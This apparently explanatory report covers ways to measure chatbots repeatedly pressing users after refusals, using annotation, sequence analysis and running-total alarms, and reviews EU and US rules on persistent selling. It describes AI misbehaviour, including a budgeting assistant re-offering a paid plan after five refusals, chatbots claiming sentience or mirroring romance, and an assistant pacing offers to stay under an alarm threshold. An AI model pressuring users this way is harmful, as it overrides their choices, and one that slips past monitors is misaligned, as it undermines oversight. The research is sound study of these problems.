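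To measure agreement between two annotators, researchers first have to match the episodes each one marked. Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier combine the two steps in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*. Their coefficient reflects both where the annotators placed each episode and which category they gave it. Mathet's *The Agreement Measure γcat* adds a coefficient that sets aside differences in position, so researchers can check whether annotators agree on the kind of pressure even if they disagree about where it started.

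A written boundary rule would prevent many of these disputes. For example, the rule could say that an episode runs from the first request to the user's acceptance, or to the last re-ask if the user never accepts. Software can then work out the boundaries from the links. Marking episodes by hand is worthwhile mainly when the pressure includes more than requests.

### Scoring whole conversations

A conversation-level scale can include repetition in its definitions. Suppose 0 means the assistant never asked again, 1 means it asked again once, 2 means it asked again several times, and 3 means it continued after the user told it to stop. On this invented scale, the budgeting user's full history scores 2, and the history of the user who wanted reminders scores 0. If annotators score the budgeting user's three sessions separately, each scores only 1.

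*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study to use definitions of this kind, looked at a different problem, *disempowerment potential*, which is the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the disempowerment potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

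Several of these levels depend on repetition. A user is rated mild for "occasionally" asking for Claude's opinion on values, moderate for doing so "regularly", and severe for "systematically" leaving moral judgements to Claude. Nobody can tell from a single message whether a person does something regularly, so these definitions only make sense for a whole conversation.

The repetition in this study comes mostly from users. In one group of conversations, people returned 50 to 100 times or more to ask what to write to someone they were attracted to, and often used Claude's wording unchanged. The same kind of definition would work for persistent pressure, where the chatbot is the one that asks regularly.

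Sharma and colleagues also report that the risk mostly escalated over a conversation when users' beliefs were at stake, but mostly stayed level for value judgements and actions. They didn't measure the risk at the start and end of each conversation. Instead, Claude summarised each conversation, software grouped similar summaries, and Claude wrote a description of each group and classified it. For beliefs, 132 descriptions represented 7,200 conversations. The researchers noticed during development that group descriptions weren't always faithful to the transcripts.

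More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose test on a scale with only four levels. A rater who answered "mild" every time would pass it for every conversation that the human didn't rate "severe".

One score for a long conversation can also hide a decline. Morrin describes a test OpenAI published in October 2025, which measured how GPT-5 responded over 40 turns of conversation about suicide and self-harm. The August version gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation got longer, while the October version stayed more stable. Two models could have the same average over 40 turns even if one was much worse by the end. Morrin therefore wants researchers to evaluate the whole dialogue but report the results turn by turn.

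Whole-conversation scores also give researchers fewer data points. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues had nine simulated users each hold three 12-turn conversations, one under each of three policies, so each comparison between two policies rests on nine pairs of conversations. Regular grounding prompts reduced the chatbot's endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. The p-value was 0.008, and with nine pairs the exact test they used can't give one below 2/512, or about 0.004, however large the effect is.

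### Testing which act follows which

Lag-sequential analysis starts from a list of labelled acts in the order they occurred. The researcher picks an act, such as a refusal, counts how often a second act comes a set number of steps later (the lag), and compares this with how often the second act occurs in general.

The result for the budgeting transcript depends on the lag. Six of the eleven assistant turns from turn 2 onwards are offers, but at a lag of one assistant turn, an offer follows none of the five refusals, so the assistant seems to respect the user's answer. At a lag of two, an offer follows all five refusals, although only five of the ten assistant turns from turn 3 onwards are offers. Researchers can avoid depending on a single lag by testing several or by checking whether an offer appears anywhere in the next few turns.

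Even with the right lag, the usual comparison can be misleading. It tests whether a refusal makes another offer more likely, but the budgeting assistant makes an offer every second turn whatever the user says. An assistant that respected refusals would make fewer offers after "no" than after "remind me later". With data from both users, an analyst would find offers equally common after either reply. That is evidence that the assistant ignores refusals, but the analyst might report it as a null result.

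*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of analysis to 14 humanlike behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have feelings. A language model played the user in 960 conversations with each of four chatbots from 2024, and each conversation had five pairs of messages. Other models labelled each reply for 13 of the behaviours, and the fourteenth, the use of first-person pronouns, was counted directly.

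For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the chatbot's opening reply, so a test that stopped at one reply would have missed those appearances. Morrin cites the study as finding that such behaviours "snowball", but the timing of first appearances can't establish that. A behaviour with the same 10% chance of occurring in every reply would first appear in replies two to five in about 76% of the dialogues that contained it.

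Analysing how each reply relates to the next comes closer to registering repetition. After a reply with humanlike behaviour, the chatbot was more likely to show such behaviour in its next reply. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that one such reply may set a pattern for the conversation. Some dialogues may also contain more of this behaviour throughout, as their dialogues about friendship and life coaching did. If the behaviour occurred in 60% of replies in half the dialogues and 20% in the other half, and no reply affected the next, it would still follow 50% of the replies that contained it and only 33% of those that didn't.

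Researchers can check for this by shuffling the replies within each dialogue and repeating the calculation. Any difference that remains after shuffling comes from the mix of dialogues rather than the order of replies. The same check would help with offers, since some users may have chatbots that sell harder from the start.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) applied sequential methods to real conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm in connection with a chatbot. They developed 28 codes, including a user's delusional statements and a chatbot's claims to be sentient, and had a version of Google's Gemini 3 apply them to every message. None of the codes covers repeated requests, but the study shows how researchers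 can label single messages and still analyse their order.

Gemini labelled each message with the three preceding messages as context. That would be just enough to recognise the budgeting assistant's turn 4 as a re-ask, because the user's refusal comes three messages earlier. But at turn 6, the context would go back only to the user's opening message in the second session. With this much context, coding for re-asks would again identify three of the five.

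Moore and colleagues then looked at the three messages after each label. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was more likely to express it too, by a factor of 7.4 (apparently an odds ratio), and to claim or imply that it was sentient, by a factor of 3.9. A re-ask rate with a time limit uses the same calculation, with the refusal as the first act and the next request as the second.

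They also used the labels to predict how many more messages a conversation would contain, controlling for how far through it the labelled message came. After a message expressing romantic interest from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. It is tempting to conclude that romance keeps people talking, but the calculation can't show this. If a conversation has N messages and a fraction r of them have gone by, then

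messages remaining = N × (1 − r).

Two messages equally far through their conversations have the same r, so any difference in how much of the conversation remains must come from its length, N. The result therefore shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could cause long conversations or result from them.

A better test would start at the same point in every conversation, such as message 50, and compare how much longer conversations with and without a romantic message lasted. Studies of persistence would face the same problem. Long conversations give a chatbot more time to ask again, so they will contain more repeated requests even if those requests make people want to leave.

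The number of messages also makes the study look larger than it is. One participant's logs account for 31% of the messages. Moore and colleagues allowed for this by calculating the uncertainty across participants instead of messages, but the sample is 19 people who all reported harm, so it can't be used to estimate how common these patterns are among other users.

### Keeping a running total

The methods so far work best once the conversation is over. A running total can raise an alarm while it is still going on. The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum test in 1954 to detect when a production process had drifted away from its target. A version for offers is

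S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 0.3),

where x_t is 1 if turn t contains an offer and 0 otherwise, and the total starts at 0. Each offer adds 0.7, and each turn without one subtracts 0.3. The total can't fall below zero, so a hundred quiet turns don't earn the assistant credit for a burst of offers later. An alarm goes off when the total exceeds 2.

| Turn | Offer? | Total carried across sessions | Total reset each session | Total counting only re-asks |
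|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | No | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | No | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 7 | No | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 8 | Yes | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | No | 1.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | Yes | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 11 | No | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | Yes | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

If the software carries the total from one session to the next, the total reaches 2.3 at turn 10 and sets off the alarm one offer before the user accepts. If the software resets the total to zero each session, the total never passes 1.1, however many sessions there are.

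The user who asked for reminders received the same offers, so the alarm goes off at turn 10 for that person too. To avoid this, the software can count only re-asks. That user's total then stays at zero, while the total for the user who refused passes 2 at turn 12. An alarm at that point can prevent the sale only if the software checks the message before sending it. With a threshold of 1, the alarm would go off at turn 6. With either threshold, somebody has to link requests to refusals before the software can count re-asks.

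The values 0.3 and 2 are only illustrative. To choose real ones, a company could run the test on histories that reviewers had judged acceptable and count the turns before a false alarm, then run it on known cases of persistent pressure and count the turns before a correct alarm. Page called the average of such counts the average run length. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays correct ones.

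An assistant can stay just below the alarm threshold whatever values a company chooses. With these settings, an assistant that made an offer every fourth turn would never push the total above 0.7, even after 25 offers in 100 turns. One that made an offer every third turn would set off the alarm only at its fifteenth offer, in turn 45. The formula also counts turns rather than time, so repeating an offer after six months adds as much as repeating it after six minutes. A company could subtract an amount for each day that passes, but it would have to choose that amount too.

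### How far to trust a model as the annotator

Long conversations are expensive for people to annotate. The median conversation in the logs that Moore and colleagues collected has 14 messages, but the longest has 5,067. At ten seconds a message, an annotator would need 14 hours to read it. Researchers therefore use language models to annotate, but the models' errors can be large enough to change the findings.

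Moore and colleagues checked Gemini's labels on 560 messages against the majority label of three human annotators and got a kappa of 0.566, compared with 0.613 among the humans themselves. But half of the messages were drawn from those Gemini had already flagged. In the other half, chosen at random, Gemini flagged 49 of 280 messages. The humans agreed with only 19 of those flags and found six messages Gemini had missed, so Gemini flagged about twice as many messages as the humans did (49 versus 25).

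Agreement also varied greatly between codes. Gemini's kappa was only 0.08 for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, yet Moore and colleagues report that this code is among those that predict longer conversations. They recommend using their tool for broad statistics or to select messages for people to check. The second use would suit re-asks well, because a reviewer can confirm a re-ask by reading two short passages, the refusal and the later request.

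Sharma and colleagues had similar trouble in a separate experiment, which used Claude to assess whether chatbot responses encouraged people to give up their own judgement. Some responses got different verdicts for no apparent reason. In other cases, adding a phrase such as "but you know best" changed the verdict on identical advice. A model used to detect persistent pressure might make the same mistake and fail to flag a sixth request because it ended with "no pressure".

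### Knowing how the story ends

An annotator who knows that the user subscribed at turn 12 may judge the earlier offers more manipulative than they otherwise would. Researchers can limit this by showing the transcript one turn at a time and having the annotator label each turn before seeing the next. Hindsight is less likely to affect how annotators link requests to refusals, because turn 4 is a re-ask whatever the user does later.

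Users' own ratings may not reliably identify harmful conversations. In feedback from Claude users, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when people had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their values, often because they said they regretted it. The researchers could detect this regret only if the person expressed it in the same conversation. If a budgeting user cancelled the plan a week later and never told the assistant, the transcript would not show it.

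Morrin argues that transcripts aren't enough because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. Researchers should also ask people how certain they feel or how strong their urge to continue is. To study persistent pressure, researchers could ask new subscribers whether they wanted the plan or just wanted the offers to stop.

### The privacy cost of linking sessions

Nearly every method here works better with a user's full history, which is the most intrusive record to collect. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately because of privacy restrictions, but they call for research across several sessions because they expect small effects to add up over time.

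Moore and colleagues asked people to donate their logs, which for most participants covered many conversations. They replaced names and contact details before analysing the logs, and they won't release them in full. Only people willing to share months of private messages will donate, so the logs can't show how often an AI repeats a request to an ordinary user. Morrin would also link donated transcripts to health records, with consent, separate storage of identifying details and strict limits on access.

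A company can count re-asks without keeping the conversations. It needs only a short record of what the assistant offered, when, and how the user answered. The running total requires only one number per user. But a list of refused offers can be sensitive if the offers were for debt advice or therapy. Outside auditors would also have to trust the company's labels, because they couldn't check whether the company had recorded "maybe later" as a no without seeing the user's words.

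## Where persistence is wanted and where rules limit it

People often want a system to keep asking. Someone who sets a medication alarm expects it to go off again if they dismiss it half asleep. A good running coach doesn't accept every excuse, and tutors often ask pupils who say "just tell me the answer" to try again. If a user talks about suicide and turns down a helpline number, most people would want the chatbot to bring it up again. An annotator could count each of these as a re-ask, so a high re-ask rate doesn't prove that a system is doing something wrong.

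### Reminders that helped

In 2011, Cristian Pop-Eleches and his colleagues published a randomised trial of automated text messages in Kenya. The 431 participants had recently started treatment for HIV, which works properly only if people take nearly every dose. Some received no reminders, and the others received short or long ones, daily or weekly. Electronic caps on the pill bottles recorded each opening. Over 48 weeks, 53% of those who got weekly reminders took at least 90% of their doses, compared with 40% of those who got none.

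Daily reminders made no clear difference, although people received seven times as many as they would have with weekly reminders. The researchers suggested that people may have stopped noticing the messages or found them intrusive. More requests therefore don't always help more, even when their purpose is good.

The participants had agreed to join the study and presumably wanted to take their medicine, so the messages were not re-asks. A reminder helps someone who forgets, but the budgeting user hadn't forgotten about the paid plan.

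### Four tests for wrongful persistence

There are at least four ways to separate a welcome reminder from unwanted pressure. Persistence might be wrong if

- the user didn't ask for it (the permission test),
- the user has declined and the system offers nothing new (the new-reason test),
- refusing has become costlier (the cost test), or
- the aim serves the operator and not the user (the beneficiary test).

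Three cases show how the tests differ. In the first, a medication alarm that the user set sounds again ten minutes after they dismiss it. In the second, the budgeting assistant stops proposing the paid plan after the first refusal. A month later it reports that the price has fallen from £6 to £1, and that an alert from the plan would have saved the user a £12 overdraft fee. The third is the original assistant's sixth proposal, at turn 12.

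| Test | Requested medication alarm | Re-ask with new information | Sixth proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong |
| New reason | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Cost | Acceptable, unless the alarm gets louder | Acceptable | Unclear |
| Beneficiary | Acceptable | Acceptable, if the figures are right | Probably wrong |

The permission test separates the two budgeting users who received identical messages, as the counselling code did. But it is too strict if applied alone, because it forbids telling a user about the price cut or mentioning a helpline a second time. Permission can also conflict with what the user wants later. Someone might tell a coaching app in January to ignore all excuses, then say in March that they don't want to run today. The app could reasonably treat this as an excuse, but if the user says "stop these reminders", it should stop sending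 them.

The new-reason test comes closest to capturing the original complaint about the budgeting assistant, that it never answered the user's wish to spend less. But a language model can always generate something new, just as the assistant generated new pretexts for the same offer, so the test should require the new information to address the reason the user gave. If the user just says "no", it is harder to decide what would count. The test also wrongly rules out the requested alarm, which gives no new information and doesn't need to.

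The result of the cost test depends on whether one measures a single refusal or all of them together. Typing "no" takes no more effort the sixth time than the first, so the cost of each refusal, c, hasn't risen. But the user has already refused five times and may expect to refuse many more. The test is better at catching a chatbot that withholds help until the user answers, or a companion that responds to a goodbye with a complaint. It can also wrongly flag persistence that the user wants, since a heavy sleeper may want an alarm that gets harder to ignore.

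The beneficiary test is the hardest to apply from a transcript because most products benefit both the user and the company. A free budgeting app, for example, may help its users but also need some of them to pay. A test based only on the user's benefit would also permit a fitness app to send twenty unwanted messages a day, even though people are entitled to refuse things that would be good for them.

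A combination works better than any of the four tests alone. After a refusal, the system should ask again only if it has permission or a new reason that answers the user's objection. The exception is when someone's life or health is in serious danger. The medication alarm and the price cut pass this test, and all five of the budgeting assistant's re-asks fail it. An annotator with the full history can check for permission and for a new reason, but the cost and beneficiary tests often need information from the user or the company. The exception has to be narrow, or a company selling supplements could describe every offer as a matter of health.

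### Persistent selling under EU law

The law also judges a series of acts together in areas other than coercive control. The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, limits repeated selling in two ways.

Its Article 8 prohibits aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, so that they are likely to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 9 lists "timing, location, nature or persistence" among the factors that must be considered in judging whether a practice does this. Persistence is therefore evidence of an aggressive practice but doesn't establish one. The budgeting user would have to argue that six polite offers amounted to harassment or undue influence. The directive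 defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. A free app has little power over its users, although leaving becomes harder once they have typed in their transactions.

Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to prove what effect they had. Point 26 covers "persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, fax, e-mail or other remote media" but doesn't say how many solicitations count as persistent. Point 25, on home visits, is closer to a rule against asking again. It applies when a seller ignores a request to leave or not to return, so one further visit could violate it. Both points make an exception where national law justifies the contact as a way to enforce a contractual obligation, such as a debt.

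The words "other remote media" seem broad enough to include a chatbot. A 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, in a case between the German energy suppliers StWL and eprimo, weakens the argument that users invite a company's messages by opening its app. The case concerned adverts that appeared among the emails in a free inbox. The court held that the adverts could fall under point 26 if they were frequent and regular enough and the user hadn't consented to them, even though people had opened the inbox themselves. By the same reasoning, opening a budgeting app isn't consent to repeated offers. But the user may have agreed to advertising when signing up, and it is uncertain whether six offers in a month are frequent and regular enough.

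### Seven calls in seven days

Under Regulation F, US debt collectors must not phone people "repeatedly or continuously with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025). The rule sets two thresholds for each debt: more than seven calls to a person within seven consecutive days, or any call within seven days after a phone conversation with that person about the debt.

A collector who stays within both thresholds is presumed to comply with the rule, and one who exceeds either is presumed to violate it. When the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2020) issued the rule, it listed factors that could rebut either presumption. The trade news site insideARM therefore stresses that the rule is not a hard cap. A collector who never gets an answer could still call 364 times in 52 weeks without exceeding the weekly threshold, and someone with three debts could receive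 21 calls in a week. But the AI callers in the Chinese study phoned some borrowers almost twice a day, which would be nearly double the weekly threshold.

The rule also doesn't count calls that the person has directly agreed to within the previous seven days, according to ACA International, a trade association for collectors. The time limit on consent prevents a collector from relying for months on permission the person has forgotten giving.

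Regulation F doesn't apply to the budgeting assistant, which neither collects debts nor makes phone calls, but its two thresholds would give very different results in a chat. Six offers in a month can't exceed the limit of seven in a week. But if the user's answer to an offer counted as a conversation, the assistant would have to wait seven days before raising the plan again, and the offers at turns 4, 8 and 12 would come too early. Whether the offers at turns 6 and 10 also came too early would depend on how many days had passed between sessions. A limit that starts with the user's answer suits chatbots better, because chatbot users have usually just replied, while phone calls may go unanswered.

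Under the rule, calls from the consumer don't count towards the seven-call limit, as insideARM explains, but a conversation during such a call does start the seven-day wait. A similar rule for chatbots would let users open the app as often as they liked, but the chatbot couldn't treat each visit as permission for another offer.

Limiting one channel can move the pressure elsewhere. The National Consumer Law Center (2022) found that debt collectors appeared to comply with the call limits, but many consumer advocates had noticed more emails and texts from collectors since the rule took effect in November 2021. Collectors had also changed their practices during the pandemic, so it is difficult to say what the rule caused. In an example from the CFPB's official commentary, a collector makes seven unanswered calls in a week and also sends several unsolicited emails. The calls alone meet the numerical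 limit, but a separate ban on harassment still applies to the collector's conduct as a whole. Similarly, a company that limited offers only within chats could send the rest as notifications.

### When US law treats nagging as deception

No such numerical limit applies to most US companies that nag their users, because they are not debt collectors. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, argues that repeated prompts can still break US law if they would lead a reasonable user to think an optional action is compulsory. He considers Instagram's recurring request to turn on notifications a borderline case, because the wording presents the choice as optional but the repetition suggests otherwise.

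The company doesn't have to intend the deception. Dickinson describes how developers can produce misleading prompts by accident when they test several designs and keep the one that gets the most people to click "yes". A company that trained a chatbot to maximise subscriptions could also mislead users by accident. But a reasonable user of the budgeting assistant would know that the plan was optional, so Dickinson's argument probably wouldn't apply, however annoying the offers became.

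### Harm that builds up under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies only if the system also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. It has been in force since February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it that month.

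The Act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time. The Commission's guidelines also list cumulative effects, severity, duration and the vulnerability of the people affected among the factors that help decide whether harm is significant. A regulator can therefore consider what happened over several months, even if each message did very little harm.

But this only helps to prove harm, and a regulator would still have to show that the system used a prohibited technique. The budgeting case would probably fail on both counts, since the offers are made openly and the user loses £6 a month until they cancel. A regulator would have a stronger case against a companion chatbot that used guilt over several months to talk someone out of medical treatment. The company need not have intended the harm, which matters for behaviour that emerges from training. However, the guidelines aren't binding,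 and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The EU's Digital Services Act already describes something close to a re-ask. It says the Commission may issue guidelines on interfaces that repeatedly ask users to make a choice they have already made. But the Act's rule on manipulative interfaces applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and excludes practices that the 2005 directive covers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a new proposal would close this gap by extending the rule to every trader with an online interface.

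The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all member states. It would keep the substance of the directive's rules on aggressive practices and its list of banned practices. It would also prohibit interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) counts 52 banned practices, ten of which are dark patterns.

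One of those ten may be very close to persistent pressure. According to Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare*, a Romanian news report, the draft Euronews saw before publication listed repeatedly pressing consumers to change a choice they had already made. The Commission's earlier consultation used broader wording. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* says it described nagging as repeatedly requesting or urging a particular choice. That would cover both budgeting users, while the draft's wording would cover only the one who had refused. The published text may differ from the leaked draft, and it may change again before it becomes law.

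The proposal could also affect chatbots that plead with users who say goodbye. It makes clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A companion app could therefore break the rules on aggressive practices by pressing someone to stay, even if they never spent money. Sibony and colleagues regard this as a clarification of existing law, but it would make it harder for companies to argue that only purchases matter.

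Adults could also switch off some features designed to keep them using a product, including notifications unconnected to their own activity and features that simulate personal relationships (Legal 500, *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons*, 2026). An off switch could stop a companion's unprompted messages, but it might not stop the budgeting assistant, which makes its offers during a conversation and ties them to what the user has just typed. Kathleen Van Brempt, a member of the European Parliament, told The Brussels Times that an off switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on the user (*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*). Her group wants addictive features to stay off until the user explicitly agrees to them.

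Under the proposal, the Commission could add dark patterns to the banned list without a new law, which might help if unforeseen forms of pressure from chatbots emerge. It could also fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the largest cross-border infringements. But the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and Jones Day reports no timetable for adoption. The German government argued in October 2026 for amending the existing directives instead, according to Mediafax. If the proposal passes unchanged, it will not apply until 12 months after it enters into force, and the 2005 directive remains the law until then.

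### Limits that developers set themselves

Some developers have set their own limits. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked documents about Meta's plans for chatbots that message users first. A chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages in that time. If the user didn't answer the first follow-up, the chatbot would not send another.

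This limit is clear, and software can enforce it with only dates and a count of messages. It treats silence as a refusal, which some of the codebooks above would not. But as reported, it covers messages that arrive after the user has left, not requests within a conversation. The budgeting assistant would comply with it, since the user opened all three sessions and answered every offer.

AI companies also publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. Businesses that build products on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their interests through tactics such as false urgency, threats or exploiting emotions. An annotator can usually recognise all three in a single message, but the budgeting assistant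 uses none of them.

OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its models from adopting revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal of their own. That rule wouldn't stop a budgeting company from instructing the model to promote the company's paid plan. Both documents also say that a model may raise concerns about what a user is doing but should respect the user's decision. Applied to sales offers, this would come close to a rule against repeating an offer the user has declined. But the passages are about advice, and neither document says how many times a model may repeat an offer on a company's behalf.

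They also don't settle how long a model should persist when someone is in danger. Anthropic requires Claude to refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the business using it has instructed. If the person refuses, the model has to judge whether repeating the referral will help them or lead them to end the conversation.
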